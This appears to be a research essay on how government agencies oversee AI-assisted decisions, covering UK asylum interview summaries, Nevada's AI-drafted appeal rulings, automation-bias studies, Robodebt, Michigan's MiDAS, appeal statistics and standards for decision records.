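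Open Rights Group stresses that the department checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries. That estimate compares the 203 checks with about 70,000 cases over four months, but the department hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, and the tool became operational only on 27 April. The low share also matters less than it seems to, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many summaries it contains. The true failure rate on a first check is probably between 17 and 28 per cent if specialists picked the 203 at random, but it could be much lower if they picked summaries that looked doubtful.

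Such a small sample is bad at finding rare faults. Suppose the tool confuses the claimant with his brother in one summary out of 500. A random check of 203 summaries would have about a two-thirds chance of missing this fault, though in 50,000 cases the fault would affect 100 people. The sample also can't show whether summaries are worse for speakers of a particular language, since it may include only a few of them.

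The Home Office's main answer is that caseworkers don't rely on the summaries. In April, an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris (2026), the minister, replied in *Asylum* that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. He did not mention a filter like the one in the pilot. The department has since told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It does not plan an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage.

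The policy search gets even less scrutiny. In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had ended.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had written only 10,000 summaries in that time, a failure rate of 15 per cent would mean 1,500 bad ones. A caseworker who notices a mistake may ignore the summary and get on with the case, so we can't infer from the seven reports how many mistakes caseworkers noticed. But the department seems to learn very little about the tool's errors from the caseworkers it relies on to find them.

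The claimant would be the best person to check a summary because he knows what he said. He can correct the record of his interview, but he doesn't see the summary, and the department doesn't tell him the tool exists.

### Looking for a sentence that isn't there

Suppose a man says on page 9 of his transcript that soldiers detained him, and on page 41 that one of them later threatened to kill him if he talked about it. If the summary adds a prison sentence he never mentioned, the caseworker can search the transcript for "prison" and find nothing. If the summary leaves out the death threat, she has nothing to search for, and will find the omission only by reading as far as page 41 and recognising that the threat matters.

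To find omissions reliably, then, a reviewer has to read the source that the summary was meant to save her from reading. Page references would make invented facts easier to catch, but they wouldn't help much with omissions because a missing fact has no reference. The pilot's designers left references out of the summaries to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

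Ministers say both that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record. This is slightly overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. A caseworker who conducted the interview may also remember the death threat. But caseworkers are unlikely to have saved a third of their reading time without reading something less carefully.

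The savings may not have carried over to live use either. The investigation found that after April 2026 the department made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions per month than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 per cent. These figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, because the queue of undecided claims had also halved in the year to June, leaving fewer cases to decide.

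Caseworkers were making many mistakes before the summaries arrived. Tuckett (2026) calculated in the borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework*, that only 54 per cent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75 per cent. The Home Office's own figure was 62 per cent. Inspectors found that caseworkers had explored and assessed important facts poorly. In a survey, 84 per cent of caseworkers said that senior managers put quantity first, and 2 per cent said quality. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months.

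Managers could cite these figures in favour of the tool, because a tired caseworker who misses a fact in a long transcript might find it in a summary. But the figures also make it hard to rely on the same caseworker to notice what the software leaves out. The next layer of checking was no stronger. When senior caseworkers reviewed specialists' assessments of decisions, they rated only 38 per cent satisfactory, and some units skipped these reviews altogether.

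Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, which the department forbids. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. Bot Mutiny notes that WIRED's report doesn't establish whether either approved tool was involved. Either way, an official issued the refusal with the citation in it.

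### Nevada's five-minute rulings

Nevada planned to go further and have software draft whole rulings. When someone in the state appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2024 the employment department announced that Google's software would process the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend an outcome and give an analysis. Writing a ruling took three hours on average, and the software would do it in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. A referee would check the draft and sign it.

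One critic, quoted in the headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, objected that the state would save so much time only if the review was "very cursory". In May 2025, a state official said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the software took two minutes and the referee could spend another three to five checking its work. A transcript of a one-hour hearing might contain 9,000 words, which would take more than half an hour to read. The referee has heard the testimony herself, so she may not need to read it all, but she can hardly compare a ruling with the documents and the law in five minutes.

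The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in 2026 the department was still preparing to introduce the tool within weeks, although Route Fifty had described it as already in use. In tests on old appeals, the software had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had been fixed and that teaching the software to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The department now expected the human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. Some simple appeals had taken only 10 minutes without the software, so the tool might save no time on those.

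The contract requires the software to reach decisions that state workers judge correct in 90 per cent of cases. If it only just meets that standard, 100 of every 1,000 drafts will be wrong, and a referee who catches half of them will sign the other 50. Errors she misses may also be hard to undo. Pasquale reports experts' warnings that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, which matters most for disputed facts and for whether a witness was believable.

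In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to a report that Pasquale quotes. Both judges later told a senator that the orders had gone out before their usual review, so the episode shows how easily an office can skip that review but doesn't test whether it catches errors. Lawyers in the two cases, who knew the files and had a reason to read every line, noticed the errors.

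### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified only 20 per cent correctly when it was wrong. The radiologists had all the evidence on screen, whereas a caseworker has to find hers in a long transcript.

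Newer experiments with language models have found similar results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent overall, compared with 85 per cent for the others, although both groups had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors would do better alone, but it does suggest that training people to be careful isn't enough.

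The effort required to disagree also affects what reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, and paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. Nevada's plan also makes disagreeing more work. A referee who agrees with the draft only has to sign it, but one who disagrees must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

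Not every study finds that officials defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal over an algorithm used on childcare benefits had just shaken the Dutch government. The result also doesn't rule out that people defer too much to both kinds of adviser. A caseworker might trust a colleague's bad summary just as readily, but a single software system could write the summaries for every interview in the country.

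Better models should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, a 2024 model. This would help most claimants, but the remaining errors might become harder to spot. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Reading a summary is a different task, but a caseworker who has found nothing wrong in 99 summaries will probably read the hundredth less suspiciously.

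In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and, drawing on research of this kind, argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that the requirement also does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead.

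The claim that people can't do the job is somewhat too strong. The experienced radiologists still classified nearly half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and without them every wrong suggestion would have stood. But Green's demand for evidence applies well to the Home Office. When asked about bad summaries, the department points to its caseworkers, but it has published nothing that measures how many bad summaries they catch.

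### Deciding before seeing the draft

Researchers have tried to make reviewers think before the software influences them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to slow down, for example by making their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that relies on staff preferences may choose a less effective design.

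In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it when it was wrong, but also when it was right. They didn't take longer, probably because they had to look at the X-ray anyway.

An official who uses software to draft a refusal could follow this order with little extra work by noting her grounds before she asks for a letter. Any ground in the draft that she hadn't listed would then stand out. Noting her grounds first would also help her meet the duty of active consideration that Australian courts impose on some decision-makers, though she could still get the facts wrong.

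For summaries, the same order removes most of the time saving, because the caseworker has to read the transcript first. The summary could still be useful after she has noted the facts she considers important. If it includes a death threat that she missed, she can go back to page 41. The summary's own omissions do less damage because she has already read the transcript. An agency unwilling to give up the time saving could at least use this order for refusals, where a missed fact may send someone back to danger.

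An agency can also measure what its reviewers catch. It could take closed cases, remove one decisive fact from some summaries, add a false one to others, and ask caseworkers to decide the claims again without telling them which summaries it had altered. If they noticed 80 per cent of the false facts but only 20 per cent of the omissions, the agency would know that review was a much weaker safeguard against omissions. For a realistic test, the Home Office could have used the bad summaries that its specialists removed from the pilot in 2024.

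## Who has to find and prove the error?

If an official signs a draft without noticing a mistake, the person harmed has to find the mistake, collect evidence of it and persuade someone to look again. An agency that skips a check therefore leaves that work to the people who appeal, and decisions that nobody appeals go unchecked.

The burden of testing differs from the legal burden of proof. A visa applicant normally has to prove that she qualifies, which is reasonable because she holds most of the evidence. That doesn't mean she should also have to find out whether the department misread what she sent. When an agency demands money or accuses someone of fraud, the agency usually has to prove its claim in law. In practice, it can still shift the work of checking onto that person by sending a demand and treating silence as agreement.

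How much work it takes to find an error depends partly on the decision letter. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a hypothetical case, which draws on a real Dutch one, of a restaurant owner who applies for a pandemic bonus on a government website. The site displays a page saying she is ineligible, gives no reason and blocks any correction. She can't tell whether she mistyped a figure or failed to meet a condition, so she has to check everything.

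A specific reason narrows the search for an error, which is why Adé could answer hers so quickly, but it can also require more proof. If a benefits office writes that a man's income is unclear, he can send whatever evidence he has. If it writes that he earned €2,410 from a second employer in March, he has to show that he didn't, and a tribunal will probably assume that somebody looked the figure up. A model that misread his file can produce that sentence in a second, but he may need weeks to refute it. He may also never see the source of the claim. UK asylum claimants don't see the summaries of their interviews, although specialists failed 22 per cent of the summaries they checked. Canadian applicants who blame the software have to link it to a concrete error.

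### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no language model, but from 2015 to 2019 it shifted the burden of testing decisions onto hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services paid benefits according to what recipients earned each fortnight, and it had long compared the earnings they reported with the annual figures that employers sent to the tax office. Before Robodebt, its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details.

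The new scheme targeted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. To achieve this, the department wanted the process to run online with as few staff as possible.

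The system sent each recipient a request to explain the discrepancy. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then recalculated her benefit as if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Any resulting overpayment became a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose, with invented benefit rules, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She receives a demand for A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty.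 She owes nothing, because the law based her benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

Such cases were normal. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

### Proving that a fortnight was empty

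To clear herself, the student has to show that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights several years ago. Employers don't issue payslips for fortnights without work, so she needs the payslips for the fortnights she did work, to show that they account for the whole A$13,000.

The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme's reviews went back about five years. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand these records itself. Its officers had used that power under the old procedure, but the new one left people to get the records themselves, though they were the least able to do so.

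Many people didn't know they had to find and prove the error. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Those who did respond could incur a debt by truthfully confirming the employer's name and annual income shown on the website, because the system then averaged that income.

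The debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. A sentence such as "we assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have shown the student what was wrong. A more fluent letter, written by a model, might have hidden the error by stating that she earned A$500 in the fortnight ending 14 March. She or a tribunal might have taken this for a fact from her employer's records.

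From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The department had ample warning from its pilot, which led the Commission to conclude that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

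### Appeals that changed one case at a time

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won because its members held that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. As The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, the department could have challenged the rulings at a higher level of the tribunal, but that would have made them public. The first level didn't publish its decisions, so the next recipient had to work out the same argument independently.

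The department used a similar tactic in court. When a woman named Masterton sued in 2019, it recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In a second case, *Amato*, the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The minister stopped relying on averages alone that November, after the government's solicitor-general had advised that they could not prove a debt.

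The Royal Commission found that the department responsible for social security policy had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change. In the overview that Tasmanian Times reprints, the Commission describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

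The scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures, from Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, are the latest and differ slightly from the Commission's. In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Eligibility depended on how the department had calculated the debt, so nobody needed old payslips to get the money back. The department could have checked its own decisions for averaging at any time.

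Victims have to do more to get further compensation. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a settlement that adds A$475 million to an earlier A$112 million settlement. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for it. Those who repaid money can get A$1,750 without proving anything, but to get A$1,000, those who never repaid any must show that the debt harmed them. Any money left over goes back to the government.

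Robodebt's central rule was unlawful and officials hid this, so the scheme isn't a pure example of a misplaced burden of proof. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) separately objected to making people reconstruct their earnings from years before, which would be a problem even under a lawful rule. The Commission recommended that the agency normally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. It also wanted the tribunal to publish important first-level rulings and senior officials to hear about them, so that one person's appeal could help others.

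### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan unemployment agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found an error rate of 93 per cent. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged imposing large penalties without anyone double-checking the computer's conclusions.

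Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that one cause of the errors was a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. An employee who opened the file would probably have noticed the gap, but the accused were in a worse position to do so. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time.

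InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies the famous 93 per cent error rate to findings that no human had reviewed. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings, or 40 per cent, were false, but it was still checking. A lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 reversals, or 70 per cent. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a 92 per cent "error rate", because appeals had affirmed only 8 per cent of the fraud findings. That figure covers only people who appealed, so the error rate among everyone accused may be very different.

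Compensation was slow and partial. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the $20 million settlement covers about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused, because it is limited to those whose pay or other assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015. The people it covers waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### What appeals leave uncorrected

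Appeals correct few errors when few people appeal. Suppose an agency makes *E* wrong decisions, a share *a* of the people affected appeal, and a share *s* of those appeals succeed. Appeals then correct *asE* errors and leave *E*(1 − *as*) uncorrected.

In an illustrative case, 9,000 refusals are wrong, and people appeal 12 per cent of them and win 80 per cent of those appeals.

| Situation | Wrong refusals | Corrected | Left standing |
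|---|---|---|---|
| 12% appeal, 80% of them win | 9,000 | 864 | 8,136 |
| Every appeal wins | 9,000 | 1,080 | 7,920 |
| Twice as many appeal | 9,000 | 1,728 | 7,272 |
| Agency prevents half the errors | 4,500 | 432 | 4,068 |

Even a perfect appeal body would leave 7,920 people wrongly refused, because they never appeal. For appeals to correct half of the 9,000 errors, 62.5 per cent of all the people wrongly refused would have to appeal.

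An agency might reply that checking every refusal takes too much staff time. Suppose the 9,000 errors are among 100,000 refusals, an official needs 15 minutes to check one against the file, and an appeal takes the affected person ten hours. Checking every refusal would take the agency 25,000 hours. If it checks none, the 1,080 wrongly refused people who appeal spend 10,800 hours, a lower total only because the other 7,920 gave up. If all 9,000 had appealed, they would have spent 90,000 hours.

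Agency checks also miss errors, and sometimes the affected person can check most easily, as with the borrower's misrecorded income. It would have taken the student a minute to say when she lost her job. It was unfair to ignore what she had already reported and then demand payslips that her employer or the department could have found more easily.

### Four million denials and half a million appeals

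Medicare Advantage gives some idea of how often people appeal. These are private insurance plans within the US public health programme for older people, and patients often need the insurer's approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

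That means about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so roughly 3.7 million denials stood. The data don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest, so they are evidence only about appeals in general.

The appeals do not show that about 80 per cent of all the denials were wrong. Patients and doctors, like the veterans whose board graded itself, may appeal mainly the weaker decisions. Or the sickest and most confused patients may give up however strong their case is. A persuasive letter could make this worse by discouraging people whose denials contain errors that are hard to see.

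The published figures don't show how many denials were wrong. People appealed only 11.5 per cent of denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 9.3 and 97.8 per cent of denials were wrong. The range is wide because insurers could have been right in every case that nobody appealed, or wrong in all of them, which would leave only the 2.2 per cent of denials upheld on appeal as correct. Even 9.3 per cent may be too high. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked documents that the insurer saw only on appeal, in which case the original denial could have been reasonable.

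Comparing insurers doesn't help much in estimating the error rate either. If only people with strong cases appealed, insurers with few appeals should lose a high share of them. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent of denials, but also the lowest reversal rate, 51 per cent. However, Kaiser is unusual in generally running its own hospitals, so this is weak evidence. To estimate the real error rate, somebody would have to take a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed and decide them again.

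For the same reason, the formula shouldn't simply use KFF's percentages. In the formula, *a* and *s* cover only people whose decisions were wrong, while KFF's rates cover everyone an insurer denied. The illustrative figures resemble KFF's, but the true values of *a* and *s* could be higher or lower.

### Millions of reasons from platforms

The European Union has done more than most jurisdictions to make bulk decisions public. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove or restrict a user's content to send the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms must also submit these statements to the European Commission's *DSA transparency database*, where anyone can search and download them.

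Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, puts the reversal rate at 39.1 per cent for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, using self-reported figures from very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. A few companies dominate that total.

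These large numbers of corrected mistakes suggest that people do complain when it is free and easy. But the Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of moderation decisions, so it shows how often complaints succeed but not how many people complain. The database can show how often a platform cites its spam rule, but somebody would have to look at the posts to check whether they were spam.

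Outside review is much rarer. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. These users made the effort to go outside the platform, so their success rate is also weak evidence about everyone else's posts.

### When appellants use AI too

People affected by a decision now have the same writing tools as agencies. They can use a language model to explain a refusal, suggest which document would answer it and draft the appeal. This should help most with the first obstacle, since someone who would never have written a formal letter can now send one the same evening.

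Appeal bodies have begun to react to AI-generated correspondence. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals from people whose requests for environmental information a public body has refused. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office stopped taking appeals by email in April 2026 and now accepts them only through a web form or by post. The office told TheStory.ie that AI-generated correspondence can be inaccurate and include large amounts of irrelevant material.

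In internal messages, one official wrote that some appeals were so long that "you are at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it". The form limits the number of words, though a colleague noted that people could still paste in AI text. Another worried about accessibility for people who struggle with technology. The office promises help for disabled people and says it has no evidence that automated appeals are a risk. Each appeal costs €50, which should deter anyone from filing thousands.

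The officials have much the same complaint as refused applicants. Both receive a fluent text that took its sender almost no time to produce, and have to find out which parts are true. A word limit makes checking quicker but doesn't make the remaining text more accurate.

TheStory.ie doesn't report how the AI-assisted appeals fared, so the Irish case can't show whether the tools help people win. They probably help more with writing than with evidence. A model could have identified the probable error in the student's averaged debt and drafted a request to her old employer, but it couldn't have produced the payslips.

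More appeals could still correct more errors. Suppose that, in the example of 100,000 refusals, 3 per cent of the 91,000 people whom the agency rightly refused also appeal, all unsuccessfully. The appeal body receives 3,810 appeals and corrects 864 errors. Now suppose AI makes appealing so easy that 24 per cent of the wrongly refused and 12 per cent of the rightly refused appeal. The body receives 13,080 appeals, more than three times as many. If it decides them as well as before, it corrects 1,728 errors, twice as many.

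The reversal rate would fall from 23 to 13 per cent. An agency could cite this as proof that AI had flooded the system with bad appeals, and it would be partly right, but 864 more people would also have got what they were owed. That gain would shrink if the overworked appeals body started missing good cases, and it would disappear if the success rate of wrongly refused people fell from 80 to 40 per cent.

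AI partly offsets the disadvantage of people who couldn't otherwise have written an appeal, but it also shifts much of the work to whoever has to read the appeals. In Ireland, a separate office reads them, so the public body that refused the request saves itself no work by getting the decision right the first time unless it has to do more when someone appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers and online platforms handle the first round themselves. If AI brings them many more appeals, they have a reason to check more carefully before they refuse, unless they also automate the replies, in which case a patient would have to refute a second generated letter.

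## What must be recorded and disclosed for a reason to be tested?

How much work it takes to test a refusal depends largely on what the agency kept and how much of it the affected person can see. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes that a decision record is sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the documents it cites explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work it out again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it.

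Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and justifies each one by imagining a record that answers only the other nine, then asking which use would fail. The paper's examples are a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph and a change in a clinical-trial registry, but the questions also work for a benefit refusal.

### Ten questions about one refusal

Suppose Marta applies for housing support. A language model summarises her file and drafts a letter, which an official edits and sends. The letter states that her household of three had an income of €2,600 in March, above the limit of €2,300 in rule 12. It is signed "Housing Support Team" and gives her 30 days to appeal to a tribunal. In fact her son, who earns €900, moved out in February. Marta and her daughter live on €1,700, which is below the limit of €1,900 for two people.

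| Question | What the letter gives | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who claimed what? | Marta applied for housing support | Her application form |
| 2. Why was there anything to decide? | Nothing | The form, which leaves out her son, and an old tenancy agreement that lists him |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | One income figure | The source documents, the prompt and the generated summary |
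| 4. Who or what decided? | "Housing Support Team" | The official's name and what the software did |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Rule 12 and the figures | The draft and edits |
| 6. What was the outcome, and how long does it last? | A refusal | When she can reapply |
| 7. What does the decision not establish? | Nothing | A statement that the office did not find she had lied |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Three people and €2,600, by implication | A note that it depends on her son living there |
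| 9. Can anyone work it out again? | Only the comparison with the limit | The prompt, model version and settings |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | The tribunal and the deadline | The grounds it will consider |

The letter gives Marta most of what she needs to win. She can see that the office counted one person too many, and her son's new tenancy agreement proves it.

The rest of the record shows how the mistake happened. If the summary lists the son as living there, the official may never have looked at the form. The prompt shows whether she asked the model to assess the claim or to write a refusal on a ground she had already chosen. With the model version, somebody can rerun the file and look for other claimants whose old tenancy agreements led to errors by the same software.

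The draft may be the most important record to keep. Suppose it contained the sentence "The applicant states that her son moved out in February", and the official deleted it. The official then knew that the evidence conflicted and sent a letter that hid the conflict. If the office keeps only the final version, nobody can tell whether the official hid the conflict or overlooked it.

Brandes's standard requires little detail about who made the decision. In a test on real records, the name of the deciding company counted as a full answer, so "Housing Support Team" would probably pass. Advocates of traceable reasons would want the official's name, because a team can't explain why someone deleted a sentence.

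Question 7 matters because another office could read the refusal as proof that Marta had concealed a wage earner, and open a fraud case.

### Complete records can be false

An agency might turn the ten questions into a form with compulsory fields. Brandes designed a machine-readable form of this kind and found that it accepted a record with all 19 fields that answer the questions left blank. Stricter automatic checks rejected the blanks, but such checks can't tell a specific answer from a stock phrase or detect a lie. When Brandes changed a truthful record to describe a split vote as unanimous, the false version passed every check.

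Any check that relies only on the record has this problem. If an official writes that she considered Marta's form, somebody has to compare her note with something she didn't write, such as an automatic log of the documents she opened. Brandes also wants the record made when the decision is issued, because a reader can't tell an accurate account written afterwards from a rationalisation.

Brandes tried the questions on 25 statements of reasons in the EU's public database of platform decisions, one from each of 25 platforms. The database has a field for explaining why the content broke a rule, but 18 of the statements had no free text that explained this. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", the French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied a date from elsewhere to upload the statement. The sample is small, and a language model graded it before Brandes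 checked the grades. The results still suggest that platforms can fill in a compulsory field without giving the required information.

### Checking reasons against encoded rules

Software can help with question 5 by checking whether the stated reason fits the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a checker for CalFresh, California's version of the US food-benefit programme. It combines a language model with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The checker works in four steps:

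1. OpenAI's o1 model translates each provision of California's eligibility manual into a logical rule and keeps the citation. One rule is that a household whose gross income exceeds the limit for its size is not eligible.
2. The model translates the agency's stated reason into the same vocabulary.
3. The software adds the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
4. The solver checks whether the rules, facts, reason and outcome are consistent. If they aren't, it names a small set of provisions involved in the conflict.

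In one real case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was over the limit for one person. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The researchers used a limit of $2,082, and the solver found the decision letter consistent with the law. When they changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the correct provision.

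At his hearing, however, the man had argued that he'd been told his unemployment benefit wouldn't count as income. It does count, but under a different provision, so checking the letter against the income limit did not test the point he was contesting.

The researchers tested 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They paired each case with a version that had the opposite outcome. The solver classified about 98 per cent correctly. It was less reliable at naming the provisions involved. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra provisions, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

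These contradictions were easy to find, and officials would rarely write sentences like "we approved your claim because your income is too high". The test included no subtler faults, such as an outdated limit or an overlooked exemption, so it gives little support to the paper's claim that the method reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable.

The checker would probably pass Marta's letter, because a household of three with €2,600 is over the limit. If somebody entered her version of the facts too, the solver could detect a conflict but not determine which version was right. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that they can't fully encode discretion or open-ended legal standards, and that translation errors carry over into the result. The checker also can't show whether the stated reason led to the refusal.

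The checker can find a letter consistent with the rules even when the letter's reason has no basis in them. Suppose the office refused Marta because her flat has a balcony. If the encoded rules list only grounds for refusal and never state when the office must approve a claim, nothing in them contradicts the letter. An agency could still use such a checker before sending letters, to catch errors such as applying the limit for the wrong household size.

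### Two American cases about secret formulas

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged ratings that they could not check. The district based the ratings partly on how much pupils' test scores had improved, and could dismiss teachers who were rated low. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and treated its software as a trade secret. The district did not verify the ratings, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them.

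The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but it would not recalculate one teacher's rating. It said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's rating. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". He compared the case with an earlier one in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs after drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. The comparison also fits an agency that deletes its working material, as Canada's immigration department did with Chinook.

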